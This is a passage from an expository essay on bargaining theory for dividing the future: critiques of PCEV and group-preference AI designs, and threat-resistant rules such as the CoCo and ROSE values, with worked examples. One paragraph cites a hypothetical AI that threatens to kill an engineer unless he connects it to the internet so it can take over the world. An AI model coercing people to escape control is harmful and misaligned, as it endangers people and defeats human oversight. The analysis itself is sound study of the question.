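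Fred's hatred conflicts with his own principles, but a fanatic who believes that heretics deserve punishment may see nothing in himself to correct. Cederborg argues that this kind of conviction could be very stable because it is simple. The fanatic feels directly that letting heretics off is an outrage, so his view doesn't depend on reasoning that new facts could undermine. The survey in which some people agreed that a hell should be created doesn't settle whether such convictions would survive reflection, because it measured only present views. Reflection would still help if it changed only some fanatics' minds. If it changed nine in ten, the maximum punishment would have to be about ten times as bad to frighten the other parties as much.

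The same reader also doubted that the fanatics' preferences were consistent. He was discussing a variant of PCEV that allows only changes that make nobody worse off than they would be without the AI. Cederborg had described Bob, who would rather have no AI than one that leaves heretics unpunished. The reader replied that heretics go unpunished today and fanatics already trade with them, so Bob has no obvious reason to object to an AI that lets this continue. Cederborg answered that Bob objects to an unethical AI deciding the fate of the world, and only one of the two worlds contains such an AI. This preference is strange but consistent. It also matters less in the original PCEV, where the fallback is the lottery, so a delegate only has to prefer more punishment to less and doesn't have to prefer a world without AI.

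### Whether the worst outcome can be bad enough

Another reader compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes a threat or promise so large that it outweighs how unlikely it is to be true. The reader argued that if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, the lesser and maximum punishments would be almost equally bad, so heretics would have no reason to accept the lesser one to avoid a small chance of the maximum.

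In the numerical example, if nothing could be worse than −1,000, the lottery would be worth −9.01 to an ordinary delegate. The delegate would therefore refuse a punishment worth −10 but would prefer one worth −9 to the lottery. A limit on how bad things can get therefore also limits the lesser punishment, to roughly a hundredth of the worst possible when the fanatics are 1 per cent of the population. The limit rules out Cederborg's most extreme example if that example is already close to the limit, but it does not remove the fanatics' advantage.

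Cederborg replied that a chance of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is much too large to count as Pascal's mugging. He also expects the maximum punishment to be far worse than the lesser one. The heretic can understand everything that happens in the lesser punishment, while a superintelligent AI designs the maximum one to be as horrifying as possible for that particular heretic.

He then offered versions that need no astronomical suffering. In one, a man who wants everyone else punished agrees not to vote for this in return for more say over distant galaxies, and the more hateful he is, the more he gets. In another, half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics agree to spare them if they vote to punish the other half, so the people who suffer from the deal have no part in making it.

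A third version returns to animal rights. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff says he does too, but he really wants people to have the right morality, and once he learns that they would go on eating meat even when fully informed, he wants them punished. Nobody could tell the two apart in an ordinary political argument, yet PCEV would give one Jeff far more power than many Todds. The hope on Arbital was that the parliament would let a caring minority protect animals, but on Cederborg's account a vindictive member of the same movement would have more influence there.

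### Other ways of doing what a group wants

Removing the lottery would take away the fanatics' advantage, but it would also bring back the problem the lottery was meant to solve, which is that any firm majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg concludes that the underlying fault is that the AI adopts preferences about a person from a group of billions while she has no meaningful influence over which ones it adopts. He thinks such an AI is dangerous to her, and he would have it ignore most preferences about a person that she does not approve of. He already thought in 2023 that this fault affected every AI built to do what a group wants, including all versions of CEV and the majority-vote AI that Elon Musk once suggested.

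In January 2025 Cederborg supported this claim with more examples. One is an AI that picks whichever option would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. If 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would mildly like to see the other 49 per cent suffer, the AI makes them suffer. He points out that voting theorists developed this rule for elections, where a majority that barely cares about persecuting a minority would not risk a civil war to do it. A sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the persecution without the majority having to risk or give up anything.

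Another example is to add up everyone's utilities after rescaling each person's scores to have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Bob gives the top score to exactly one option and the lowest score to all the others. If there are N options, the standard deviation of his scores is about 1/√N of the distance between top and bottom, so rescaling puts his favourite about √N units above everything else. Someone who finds half of the options good and half bad ends up with a gap of only 2 units. Bob can therefore outvote about √N/2 such people, even if his favourite is an AI that hurts everyone else. With 10²¹ options, he could outvote about 16 billion of them, and there are far more than 10²¹ possible AIs to choose from.

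Cederborg also argues that no change to the voting rule could remove the underlying fault. In one example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else would rather he stopped liking it, they all feel equally strongly, and nobody cares about autonomy as such. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, so it cannot also give him a real say over preferences about himself, which would require leaving him alone.

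The example shows that the two aims can conflict. Cederborg's further claim, that any AI built to do what a group wants would probably be very bad for almost every individual, is harder to establish. It depends on how many people would still want to harm others after reflection, and on whether other people's goodwill would protect someone who had no say.

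## How threats change the terms of a bargain

The fanatics in Cederborg's parliament want the punishment they vote for, but a blackmailer wants only money and threatens harm to change the fallback, which is what each party would have without a deal. When two parties with linear values divide 100 units, the first gets 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, where d₁ and d₂ are their fallbacks. Because only the difference between the fallbacks matters, a party gains as much by making the other's fallback 10 units worse as by making its own 10 units better. Making the other's worse is usually easier, since it is usually easier to destroy things than to make them.

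### Committing to a threat before the talks

In 1953, Nash modelled bargaining with threats in two stages. Each player first commits to a threat, a strategy it must follow if talks fail. The payoffs the players would get if both threats were carried out become the fallback, and the players then agree on a deal by the Nash solution. Since the players can predict how the threats will affect the deal, each chooses the threat that will get it the best deal, even if another strategy would leave it better off after a breakdown.

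Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give essentially this example. One player can take part in a project or wreck it. If she takes part, her partner chooses whether she gets 1 and he gets 5, or she gets 2 and he gets 4. If she wrecks it, both get nothing. Without threats, she takes part and he keeps 5. But if she can bind herself to wreck the project unless he pays her, the fallback is nothing for either of them, and they split the total of 6 equally. Theories of pure competition treat such a threat as empty because she would only lose by carrying it out. Kohlberg and Neyman argue that he cannot ignore it once the two are bargaining.

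Nash supported his theory with general conditions that a solution should meet and with a model of the negotiation itself. Osborne and Pitchik, in *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry*, like that the theory predicts a single outcome, since models of firms that punish each other usually allow many. But they think it lacks a well-formulated account of why self-interested players would reach that outcome.

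### The CoCo value

If the players can pay each other in something they value equally, such as money, the model reduces to a short formula. Let s be the greatest total they can produce together, and let π₁ and π₂ be their fallback payoffs. A deal gains them s − π₁ − π₂, which the Nash solution splits equally. The first player therefore gets

π₁ + ½(s − π₁ − π₂) = ½s + ½(π₁ − π₂)

and the second gets ½s − ½(π₁ − π₂). Threats cannot change s, so they matter only through the difference π₁ − π₂, which the first player wants to make as large as possible and the second as small as possible. That contest is a zero-sum game, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. By a theorem of von Neumann's, every finite game of this kind has a value δ. The first player can guarantee a difference of at least δ, and the second can prevent anything more. With the best threats on both sides, the players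 get

½s + ½δ and ½s − ½δ

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call this the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. One makes $1 on each hot dog and the other makes $2. If they choose the same place, they split the customers evenly. They earn the most together, $240, if the $1 seller goes to the airport and the $2 seller goes to the beach. In the contest over the difference, both do best at the beach, where they would earn $50 and $100, so δ is −50. The CoCo value is then 120 − 25 = $95 for the $1 seller and 120 + 25 = $145 for the $2 seller. To reach this division, the $2 seller pays the $1 seller $55 to go to the airport.

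Both sellers would go to the beach anyway if talks failed, so neither is being nasty. The formula treats their case the same as the project example, in which the threatener would have to hurt herself to carry out her threat.

Kalai and Kalai point out that versions of the two-stage model built on the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give the same result when players can pay each other freely, so switching to either rule would not remove the reward for making threats. But unlike the Nash solution, the formula needs a common unit, because it adds and subtracts the players' payoffs. Two parties with linear values could use resources as the unit and measure a harm by how much the victim would give up to avoid it. For other parties, the formula may fail even though Nash's two-stage model still applies.

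### Threats among many players

Harsanyi extended the model to any number of players in 1963. In their simpler version of his method, Kohlberg and Neyman calculate, for every way of dividing the players into two opposing teams, the largest lead in total payoff that each team could guarantee over the other. A player's value is the average lead of the teams that include it, averaged first over teams of the same size and then over all sizes. With two players, this gives the CoCo value.

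Harsanyi was correcting an earlier method of Shapley's, which calculated separately how much a team could secure for itself and how far it could hold down its opponents, as if the team could follow both strategies at once. In the project example, Shapley's method gives the threatener 3.5 even if she would lose 1 by wrecking the project. Harsanyi's gives her 3 if she would lose nothing and 2.5 if she would lose 1. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* uses a different method for bargains with many players, in which every possible group chooses a joint threat.

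Kohlberg and Neyman use the method to estimate what bribes an official could collect, which could help in setting penalties. In their example, an official has no stake in a large number of equally valuable projects and must approve or block them all together. They estimate that the official could collect about a quarter of what the projects are worth. If two officials must both approve, they get about 42 per cent between them, and if many must approve, they get nearly everything. If either of two officials can approve alone, they get only about a twelfth. By the same arithmetic, parties with no stake in a plan to settle the galaxies could take most of its value if each could veto it.

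### A reward for inventing ways to hurt people

Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes an ugly consequence of the CoCo value. One player gains an option that is worth nothing to him but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. If they have nothing else to bargain over, s is 0, because together they do best by leaving the option unused. In the contest over the difference, using it would put him $1,000 ahead, so δ is 1,000 and the CoCo value awards him $500 at the other player's expense. This gives every player a reason to invent more harmful options, even though the options go unused.

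In general, the award is half the damage to the victim minus half the cost to the threatener, and it has no upper limit. A hostile preference raises the award. If the player would enjoy using the option as much as receiving $200, he gets $600. If he would enjoy it as much as receiving $1,200, using it increases the players' total payoff, so under the rule he uses it and the victim gets nothing in return.

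Kalai and Kalai proved that only the CoCo value meets six conditions, which include efficiency and a requirement that giving a player less information never helps her. Diffractor blames the condition that more options never lower a player's value. The proof uses this condition to treat each player as if she were locked into her most effective threat. In a game where the CoCo value is 0 for both players, δ is 0, so the first player has a strategy that leaves her at least level with her opponent, whatever he does. (Adding constants to the payoffs turns any other game into one like this.) If she could play only that strategy, and he gained an extra option that guaranteed a total of 0, she would still never do worse than he does. Another of the conditions would then give her at least as much as him, and therefore at least 0. By the condition Diffractor blames, restoring her other options can't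 lower this. The same argument gives him at least 0, so both get exactly 0.

The game of Chicken suggests why one might reject the condition about options. Two drivers speed towards each other. In an illustrative set of payoffs, a driver who swerves alone gets 0 and the other gets 4, both get 2 if they both swerve, and both get −10 if they crash. Diffractor argues that if one car had no steering wheel, any sensible opponent would swerve, so the driver without a wheel would get 4. With a wheel, he would average 2 because his opponent could demand that he swerve half the time, so the extra option would hurt him. The CoCo value gives each driver 2 with or without the wheel, because the opponent can always threaten a crash that would be equally bad for both.

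Diffractor would concede a lot to someone whom chance had locked into doing terrible harm, but sees no reason to concede anything to someone who could choose not to do it. One reader replied that in a game of chicken, a driver who still has a steering wheel can also decide to go straight if talks fail, and has a reason to do so if it gets him better terms. On that view, treating players as locked in is not absurd. Diffractor's post left the problem open, and the ROSE value is one later attempt to solve it.

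In a comment on *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, an earlier post in the series, Vanessa Kosoy doubts that such threats are a real problem. She attributes the dislike of them to empathy and morality, and considers empathy just part of a person's utility function. But there are also practical reasons to worry, because developing weapons takes resources and somebody may use them if talks fail.

### Telling a threat from an offer

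Suppose one man threatens to break your window unless you pay him, and a glazier offers to mend your broken window if you pay him. In both cases, you can pay and have a whole window, or keep your money and have a broken one. But if they had left you alone, your window would have stayed whole in the first case and broken in the second.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats that could cause great suffering, defines extortion by comparison with a default. One possible default is what each party would do if it simply pursued its own interests. Trade makes both parties better off than the default. In extortion, one party threatens to make another worse off than the default unless the other hands something over. Retaliation also does harm, but only in response to someone else's harmful or uncooperative act.

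This test is sometimes hard to apply. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency counts as extortion if a selfish person would by default have walked past. Yet most people have reason to support such a law, because they might need help one day. The essay suggests that people may judge a practice by whether it benefits the average person, and use the default as a rough guide.

A sadist is a harder case because hurting people is what he wants to do, and so is his default. If he accepts money to stop, the definition makes it a trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests a different baseline, the world without the threatener. In one of its examples, someone who does not care about animals threatens to mistreat them in order to extort resources from someone who does. Whether or not the victim pays, the victim will probably think the world is worse than it would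 have been without the threatener. By this test, the sadist is an extortionist too. But the test would also count the hot-dog sellers' deal as extortion, which nobody would call it. The $2 seller earns $145 under the deal and could have earned $200 at the beach without a rival.

### When extortion pays

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. The CoCo value would entitle her to $4,750 from Bob. That amount assumes she is bound to press the button if he refuses. If she isn't, Bob may not believe her threat, because pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing.

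According to *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), the central difficulty with such threats is that the threatener does not want to carry them out, either before or after they fail, so she has to bind herself. She can stake her reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent who is paid to follow through. In a similar case from ordinary bargaining, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This can fail if the seller finds the third party and pays for the buyer's release.

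Pretending to be vengeful can also make a threat credible, though Schelling thought this was probably easiest for people who really are vengeful. Someone with a hostile preference doesn't need a contract to make his threat credible, because he will want to carry it out. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that groups may one day modify themselves to produce things that others regard as bad unless the others meet their demands. If they did this by making themselves want those things, their strategic threat would become a hostile preference.

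A believable threat can be enormous without costing the threatener more, because she doesn't have to carry it out if it works. Schelling thought a threat could be too large only if its size made it hard to believe. Profiting from a threat is harder if the victim can hit back. Suppose Bob also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost her $2,500, more than twice what she is demanding. The CoCo value would still award her $4,250, because her threat would do much more damage to him than to her.

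Reputation can work for or against a threatener. Carrying out a threat makes the next one more believable, but it also drives away people who might have traded with her. A victim who pays invites more demands, so a $10,000 ransom can cost far more than $10,000. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives this as a good reason for the United States to refuse to pay ransoms, but notes that only the United States and Britain kept a G8 promise not to pay.

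These effects are weaker if the parties will never deal with each other again and nobody else is watching. The essay describes an AI that orders an engineer to connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it takes over the world anyway. After taking over, it would have no reason to kill him, so it is unclear whether it could make him believe the threat. A permanent division of the future might be similar, since it could leave few later deals in which reputation would matter.

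### What carried-out threats could cost

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that even a small risk that threats are carried out could remove much of the value that moral trade creates. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things, and some bad things may take fewer resources to produce. If carrying out threats used 1 per cent of all resources, and each unit did 50 times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good, the harm would cancel about half the value of the future.

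The effect also depends on whether a moral view limits how good or bad the future can be. Some views subtract the bad from the good before applying a limit, so plentiful goods can make up for a few bad things. Others limit the two separately. Once the good reaches its limit, adding more can't make up for anything, while the bad keeps mounting towards its own limit, if it has one. If threats consume a small but meaningful share of resources, Forethought's verdicts on whether a future achieves most of the value it could are as follows:

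| If the correct moral view… | A mostly great future is… |
|---|---|
| limits value after subtracting bad from good, and does not weigh bad heavily | likely |
| limits value after subtracting bad from good, and weighs bad heavily | unlikely |
| limits good and bad separately, and bad can at least cancel good | unlikely, with a net value of zero at most |
| limits good, but sets no limit on bad or a far larger one | unlikely, and the future is probably worse than nothing |
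| sets no limit on good, and does not weigh bad heavily | uncertain, and unlikely if the view combines poorly with others |
| sets no limit on good, and weighs bad heavily | unlikely |

Without such threats, only the views that set no limit on good would usually miss out on a mostly great future. Forethought therefore thinks people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, though it doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. These conclusions are conditional, and Forethought does not estimate how many threats anyone would carry out. It says that it has not studied the subject deeply and that little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

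People who refuse to make threats can lose heavily even if nobody carries one out. If Bob had the same button as Alice and was equally willing to use it, each would keep their $10,000 under the CoCo value. If he refused on principle to use it, he would lose $4,750. Forethought suspects that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion. Caring about others also gives an extortionist more to threaten, as with the person who cared about animals.

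### Whether rational agents would make threats

One might object that rational agents would not make threats. Carrying out a threat after it has failed is a pure loss, so a rational threatener would not do it. A rational victim would know this and refuse to give in, so nobody would threaten her. Diffractor makes the related point that an opponent chooses a destructive fallback only because it expects you to give in, and would regret that choice if talks began to fail.

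*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. The victim could resolve never to pay, and the threatener would foresee this and leave her alone. But the threatener could also resolve to carry out the threat whenever she refused, and the victim would foresee that and pay. Both outcomes are consistent with perfect prediction. Being better at prediction may even be a disadvantage. An AI that could predict a human perfectly would see any commitment the human made and have to adapt to it, while the human could not see the AI's commitments or adapt to them.

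Some agents might refuse to extort anyone because they expect similar agents to reason the same way, which makes their own restraint evidence that others won't extort them. This reasoning works only if the agents' decisions are linked closely enough, and it may not persuade an agent that is confident it will never be extorted.

Rational parties can also make commitments at the same time. Schelling describes people who bargain by letter, where an offer becomes final as soon as its author signs it. If both sign before either letter arrives, they may be stuck with incompatible demands. If the letters contained binding threats, both might have to do harm that neither wanted. A policy of never giving in to threats can prevent this, but only if the threatener learns of it before committing. The policy also fails against someone who has made himself want to do the harm so that his threat is credible.

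## Bargaining rules designed to resist threats

If all the parties accept beforehand a bargaining rule that never rewards the ability to do harm, it might protect them better than separate policies of refusing threats. The CoCo value does reward that ability, because it lets each side choose its fallback to get a better deal.

### Fallbacks that each side would really choose

The simplest fix is to set the fallback to what the players would do if talks actually failed. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* proposes using a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by switching strategies alone. As before, the players then agree on whatever gives the largest total and split the gain evenly.

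The CoCo value entitled Alice to $4,750 because she could threaten to press a button, even though pressing it would cost her $500. If the fallback is instead what the players would do in equilibrium if talks failed, she gets nothing, because she wouldn't press it. The two hot-dog sellers still get $95 and $145, because both would go to the beach even if talks failed.

The same post favors correlated equilibria instead, in which players follow a shared random signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, and no player gains by ignoring the signal. Players who can coordinate on a deal can presumably coordinate on a fallback too. Computers can also find a correlated equilibrium quickly, while finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard.

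Most games have many equilibria. In the earlier game of Chicken, one equilibrium is for the first driver to swerve and get 0 while the second goes straight and gets 4, and another is the reverse. A shared signal can mix the two in any proportion, so the fallback could justify any division from 4–0 to 0–4, the full range the drivers were disputing. With more than two players, applying the rule also requires knowing what each group could get by itself. That depends on whether everyone else forms a single opposing team or acts separately, which the post leaves open.

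Equilibrium fallbacks can also change abruptly. Suppose Bob can harm Alice by 1,000. If doing so would leave him worse off by 1, he wouldn't do it, and he gets nothing from her. If he would enjoy it as much as receiving 1, he would do it, so the fallback is 1 for him and −1,000 for her. Splitting the gain from avoiding this evenly gives him 500.5, exactly what the CoCo value would give him. A blackmailer who even slightly enjoys causing harm therefore gets his reward back. One reader of the post noticed that this gives parties an extra reason to change their preferences before the talks, but did not think it a strong objection, because the CoCo value doesn't seem to reward honesty about preferences either.

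The same reader had argued that a driver with a steering wheel could still choose to go straight, and for the same reason doubted that an equilibrium would actually occur. The reader suggested using whatever does happen when bargaining breaks down. But nobody observes the conflicts that agreements prevent, so the evidence would have to come from talks that fail. A commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* makes the related point that the victim and the threatener appear to face the same choice. Each would like to commit to a strategy that ignores what the other does.

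### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed a different rule, along with a test that such a rule should pass. In the test, every player gets buttons that destroy some of another player's utility without reducing the presser's own, regardless of what anyone else does. The buttons can be arbitrarily strong, and some players can have stronger ones than others. The rule should give everyone the same payoffs with the buttons as without them. Diffractor also wanted small changes in the players' preferences to cause only small changes in the deal, so that someone who slightly enjoys pressing a button gets only slightly more.

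His rule is the ROSE value, which stands for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. Like the CoCo value, it assumes that the players can pay each other in something they value equally. Suppose the first player commits to a strategy, and the second will respond with whatever is best for himself. She can offer him slightly more than he would get that way if he instead does whatever gives the largest total, and she keeps the rest. Ignoring the small extra payment, a given strategy therefore lets her extract

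(the largest total possible, given her strategy) − (the most he could get for himself, given her strategy)

She chooses the strategy that makes this difference as large as possible. Call the result e₁. The second player can now make an offer of his own. He promises her e₁ if they both switch to the plan with the largest total of all, s, and he keeps s − e₁. If he moves first instead, he gets e₂ and she gets s − e₂. The ROSE value is the average over the two orders:

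½s + ½(e₁ − e₂) for the first player

½s + ½(e₂ − e₁) for the second

These formulas look like those for the CoCo value, but each player now competes to extract more from the other rather than to finish ahead. That is why the buttons no longer give an advantage. If the first player commits to destroying 1,000 of the second player's utility whatever he does, the largest total and the most he could get for himself both fall by 1,000. The difference between these two amounts stays the same, so she can't extract any more.

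In the hot-dog example, if the $1 seller moves first, her best strategy is to go to the beach. The $2 seller would then also go to the beach and earn $100. They would earn more in total if he went to the airport, where he would earn $80 while she earned $100 alone at the beach, so she pays him $20 to go and is left with $80. But they would earn $240 together if they swapped places, so he proposes that, guarantees her $80 and keeps $160. If he moves first, he goes to the beach, where she would join him and earn $50. He therefore pays her $10 on top of the $40 she can make at the airport, and keeps $190. Averaged over the two orders, the rule gives her $65 and him $175, compared with $95 and $145 under the CoCo value.

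In Chicken, the ROSE value gives each driver 2. If one car has no steering wheel, its driver gets 4 and the other gets 0, because the driver who can swerve has no way to extract anything from one who can't. Diffractor had argued for this result.

Taking turns keeps both players from insisting on going first. Without this rule, two drivers who each commit to going straight and refuse to give in to threats will crash. The rule also stops the second player from committing in advance to how he will respond. Otherwise, he could threaten to hurt the first player unless she let him win, and she could answer with her own commitment about how to treat such threats. Diffractor stops at the first stage because he expects the players to fall back on extortion at every later one.

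The player who moves second sees the probabilities in the other's strategy, but not the move that results. Diffractor gives an example in which Alice calls heads, tails or pass, and Bob calls heads or tails. He pays her $1 if the calls match, she pays him $1 if they don't, and he pays her 50 cents if she passes. Bob can limit his expected loss to 50 cents by choosing at random. If the second player could see the actual call, Alice would pass when she went first and win $1 whenever she went second. Bob would then lose 75 cents on average, and he would have no reason to accept the rule.

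### Why Bob gets only what he could get for himself

The argument for the ROSE value is strongest in a simple case where Bob alone chooses an action and Alice can only pay him. Let M be the most Bob can get without payment, and let s be the largest total the two can get together. The ROSE value gives Bob M and Alice s − M, so Alice pays Bob just enough to make him willing to choose the action that produces s.

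Diffractor proves that this is the only result that meets five conditions. Each player must get at least what they could guarantee on their own. The players must reach the largest total. Adding an option that duplicates what Bob can already do must not change the result. Giving Bob more options must never leave him worse off. Finally, the rule must pass the test with the buttons.

The proof starts with a smaller game. Bob has a special option that gives him M and Alice s − M, and he keeps those of his original options that give Alice at least s − M. Bob can guarantee himself M, and Alice can refuse to transfer anything to Bob and still get at least s − M. These guarantees use up the whole total, so they must be the payoffs. Next, Bob gets buttons that destroy his own utility or Alice's. By the button test, the payoffs stay the same. Bob then gets back his other original options. Each of these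 gives him at most M and Alice less than s − M, so he could already produce the same result by taking the special option and pressing some buttons, and the payoffs still can't change. Finally, removing the buttons and the special option leaves the original game. Bob has lost options, so he can't get more than M, but he can still get M by doing what he likes best. He therefore gets M, and Alice gets s − M.

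This argument applies only when Alice cannot act. Diffractor found a similar proof for games where both players can act, but he didn't think its conditions were obvious enough to be convincing. In such games, a player doesn't always benefit from having more options, as the missing steering wheel shows. Extra options can hurt the player who moves second, but never the player who moves first.

### Strategic threats and sincere hostility

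The simple case also shows how the rule handles different kinds of harm. In each row below, Bob can harm Alice or leave her alone, and she can pay him. Both start at 0.

| Harm to Alice | Worth to Bob | CoCo value (Bob, Alice) | ROSE value (Bob, Alice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 500, −500 | 0, 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 55, −55 | 10, −10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000, −1,000 | 10,000, −1,000 |

In the first row, Bob gains nothing from the harm itself, so it is useful to him only as a threat, and the ROSE value removes the whole reward for threatening. In the second, he has a mild hostile preference, and under the ROSE value Alice pays him what the harm is worth to him, regardless of how much it would hurt her. In the third, both rules let him go ahead because the harm raises the total by 9,000. Alice would have to pay him more to stop than she would lose from the harm. Neither rule makes Bob compensate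 her, though another rule could require him to do so out of his gains.

As long as the harm to Alice is greater than what causing it is worth to Bob, the CoCo value gives him the average of the two amounts, while the ROSE value gives him only what causing the harm is worth to him. The rules therefore differ less as his hostility grows. If he would enjoy doing 1,000 of harm as much as receiving 990, he gets 995 under the CoCo value and 990 under the ROSE value.

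This gives Bob an incentive to make himself enjoy the harm, or to convince Alice that he does. Each extra unit of enjoyment is worth half a unit to him under the CoCo value but a whole unit under the ROSE value. If he succeeded, he could recover almost everything the rule was meant to deny him. Forethought's warning that groups might modify themselves to want things that others regard as bad is just as relevant here.

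One reader of Diffractor's proposal argued that the payment of 10 in the second row isn't a problem, because it is perfectly reasonable to pay someone 10 not to take an action that would make them 10 better off. That seems right if Bob wants to build a shed that would block Alice's view, but much less so if he wants to watch her suffer. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the numbers must give the same result.

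### The bomb in the group house

Extending the rule to many players is harder than it looks. The standard way to divide a joint gain among many people is the Shapley value. Suppose the players join a team one at a time. Each player gets the amount they add to what the team can earn, averaged over all possible orders of joining. One could treat each team and its opponents as two large players, use the two-player ROSE value to work out what each team should get, and then apply the Shapley value.

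Diffractor rejected this method because of an example involving a bomb in a group house. The bomb will explode and leave everyone with nothing unless somebody puts a dollar into it. Treated as a player, the bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, before any payment. The housemates have much more than a dollar at stake, so they would rather pay than lose the house.

But whichever team includes the bomb has to cover the dollar. The bomb makes a team a dollar worse off by joining it, unless it joins first or last. With ten housemates, the bomb is one of eleven players and adds −1 in nine of the eleven positions, so its Shapley value is −9/11, or about −0.82. That is less than the 0 it would get by exploding, so it explodes.

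Diffractor's solution keeps the players in order instead of grouping them into two teams. With three players, the last would settle for the most he could get for himself. The second could give him that much and keep whatever else the two of them could make, so the first has to offer the second at least what he would keep. In general, each player joins those ahead of them and gets the amount by which this raises what the group can extract from everyone behind it. A player's ROSE value is the average of what they get over all the orders.

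Diffractor proves that under this rule everyone gets at least what they could guarantee on their own, and at most the highest payoff they could get in the game without payments. For the bomb, both limits are 0, so the housemates pay it exactly one dollar.

He also proves that the payoffs add up to the largest possible total, that identical players get equal payoffs, and that a player who cannot affect the outcome and does not care about it gets nothing. The rule still passes the button test. He has no proof that it is the only suitable rule for many players, and he is unsure whether it is the right one. He leaves open how to extend it to players who have private information and how to calculate it efficiently.

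### When the parties cannot pay each other freely

The parties dividing the future may have no currency that they all value equally. For two such parties, Diffractor looks for a ROSE point on the Pareto frontier. Near any point on a smooth frontier, there is a rate at which one party's utility has to fall for the other's to rise. When that rate is used to convert between their utilities, the two parties at a ROSE point fall equally short of the most each could get without pushing the other below its fallback.

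The Nash solution meets a similar condition but measures from the parties' fallbacks instead. It leaves both parties equally far above their fallbacks, so either can gain directly by making the other's fallback worse. At a ROSE point, a fallback matters only if it limits what someone could demand. Suppose two people have settled on a deal and then learn that one of them will be eaten by sharks if they fail to agree. Diffractor would have them keep the same deal, unless the old fallback had been limiting the other person's demands.

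The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain, uses both ends. To compare the three rules, suppose again that two parties with linear values are dividing 100 units, and that neither has anything else to give. The last three columns show how many units the first party gets:

| Fallback (first, second) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | ROSE point |
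|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40, 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 0, −40 | 70 | 58 | 50 |
| 0, −1,000 | 100 | 92 | 50 |
| 20, −40 | 80 | 68 | 60 |

All three rules reward a party for having 40 units of its own. In the third row, the first party has nothing but can leave the second 40 units worse off than nothing. The Nash solution rewards this as much as owning 40 units, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rewards it less, and the ROSE point is unaffected by it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, however, a large enough threat still wins the first party nearly everything. In the last row, the first party would enjoy doing the harm as much as owning 20 units. The ROSE point gives it 60 units, the same as if it owned 20 units and could not harm anyone. Sincere hostility is therefore still an advantage under the ROSE point, but the advantage does not grow with the size of the injury.

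These results depend on the second party being able to hand over only its share of the 100 units. If the second party had other wealth, the first party could use a fallback of (0, −40) to demand up to 140 units. All three rules would then give the first party 70, which fits Kalai and Kalai's earlier finding about players who can pay each other freely.

A cautious party also does better at a ROSE point, where its fear of a breakdown reduces its share less. In the earlier example, where one party has linear utility and the other has square-root utility, the cautious party gets four ninths of the resource (about 44 per cent) at the ROSE point, a third under the Nash solution and about 38 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

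Every ROSE point is at least as good for both parties as a coin toss in which the winner gets its favourite outcome and the loser can still walk away. Diffractor suggests this as a quick check on real deals, and the Nash solution doesn't always pass it. But the check is reassuring only if walking away would be tolerable for the loser. If a sadist wins the toss and the victim cannot walk away, a settlement that both prefer to the toss could still be terrible for the victim. Yudkowsky raised the same worry about starting negotiations from a random dictator.

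### Several ROSE points

Some bargains have more than one ROSE point. Suppose two parties each value their own favourite outcome at 1 and the other's favourite at 0, and a compromise is worth 0.75 to both. With a fallback of zero, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both the compromise. The compromise is a ROSE point, but so is a lottery that gives the first party's favourite with probability 1/3 and the compromise otherwise. This lottery is worth 0.83 to the first party and only 0.5 to the second. The mirror-image lottery, which favours the second party, is a third ROSE point. Each party would argue for the one that suits it best.

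Diffractor suggests that the parties bargain again over which of the three points to choose. Each would get at least 0.5 at any of them, so they could take 0.5 each as their new fallback. That limits what they can demand, and each of the two lopsided results in the next round is worth about 0.78 to one party and 0.67 to the other. Each further round would cut the remaining gap by two thirds in this example, and the parties could stop when it was too small to matter. Diffractor notes that Harsanyi had the same idea for his own solution, which also gives several answers in some games.

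He has not proved that this works in general, and it is unclear how it would work with more than two parties. A reader objected that a stubborn party could threaten to wreck everything over even a tiny remaining difference. Diffractor replied that you can't stop someone from behaving like that, but you can make sure they don't gain from it.

Some bargains may also have no ROSE point. Diffractor proved that a large class of bargaining rules always has a solution when the parties lack a common currency, but the ROSE value does not meet one of the theorem's conditions. He hoped someone could repair the proof.

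### The honest baker

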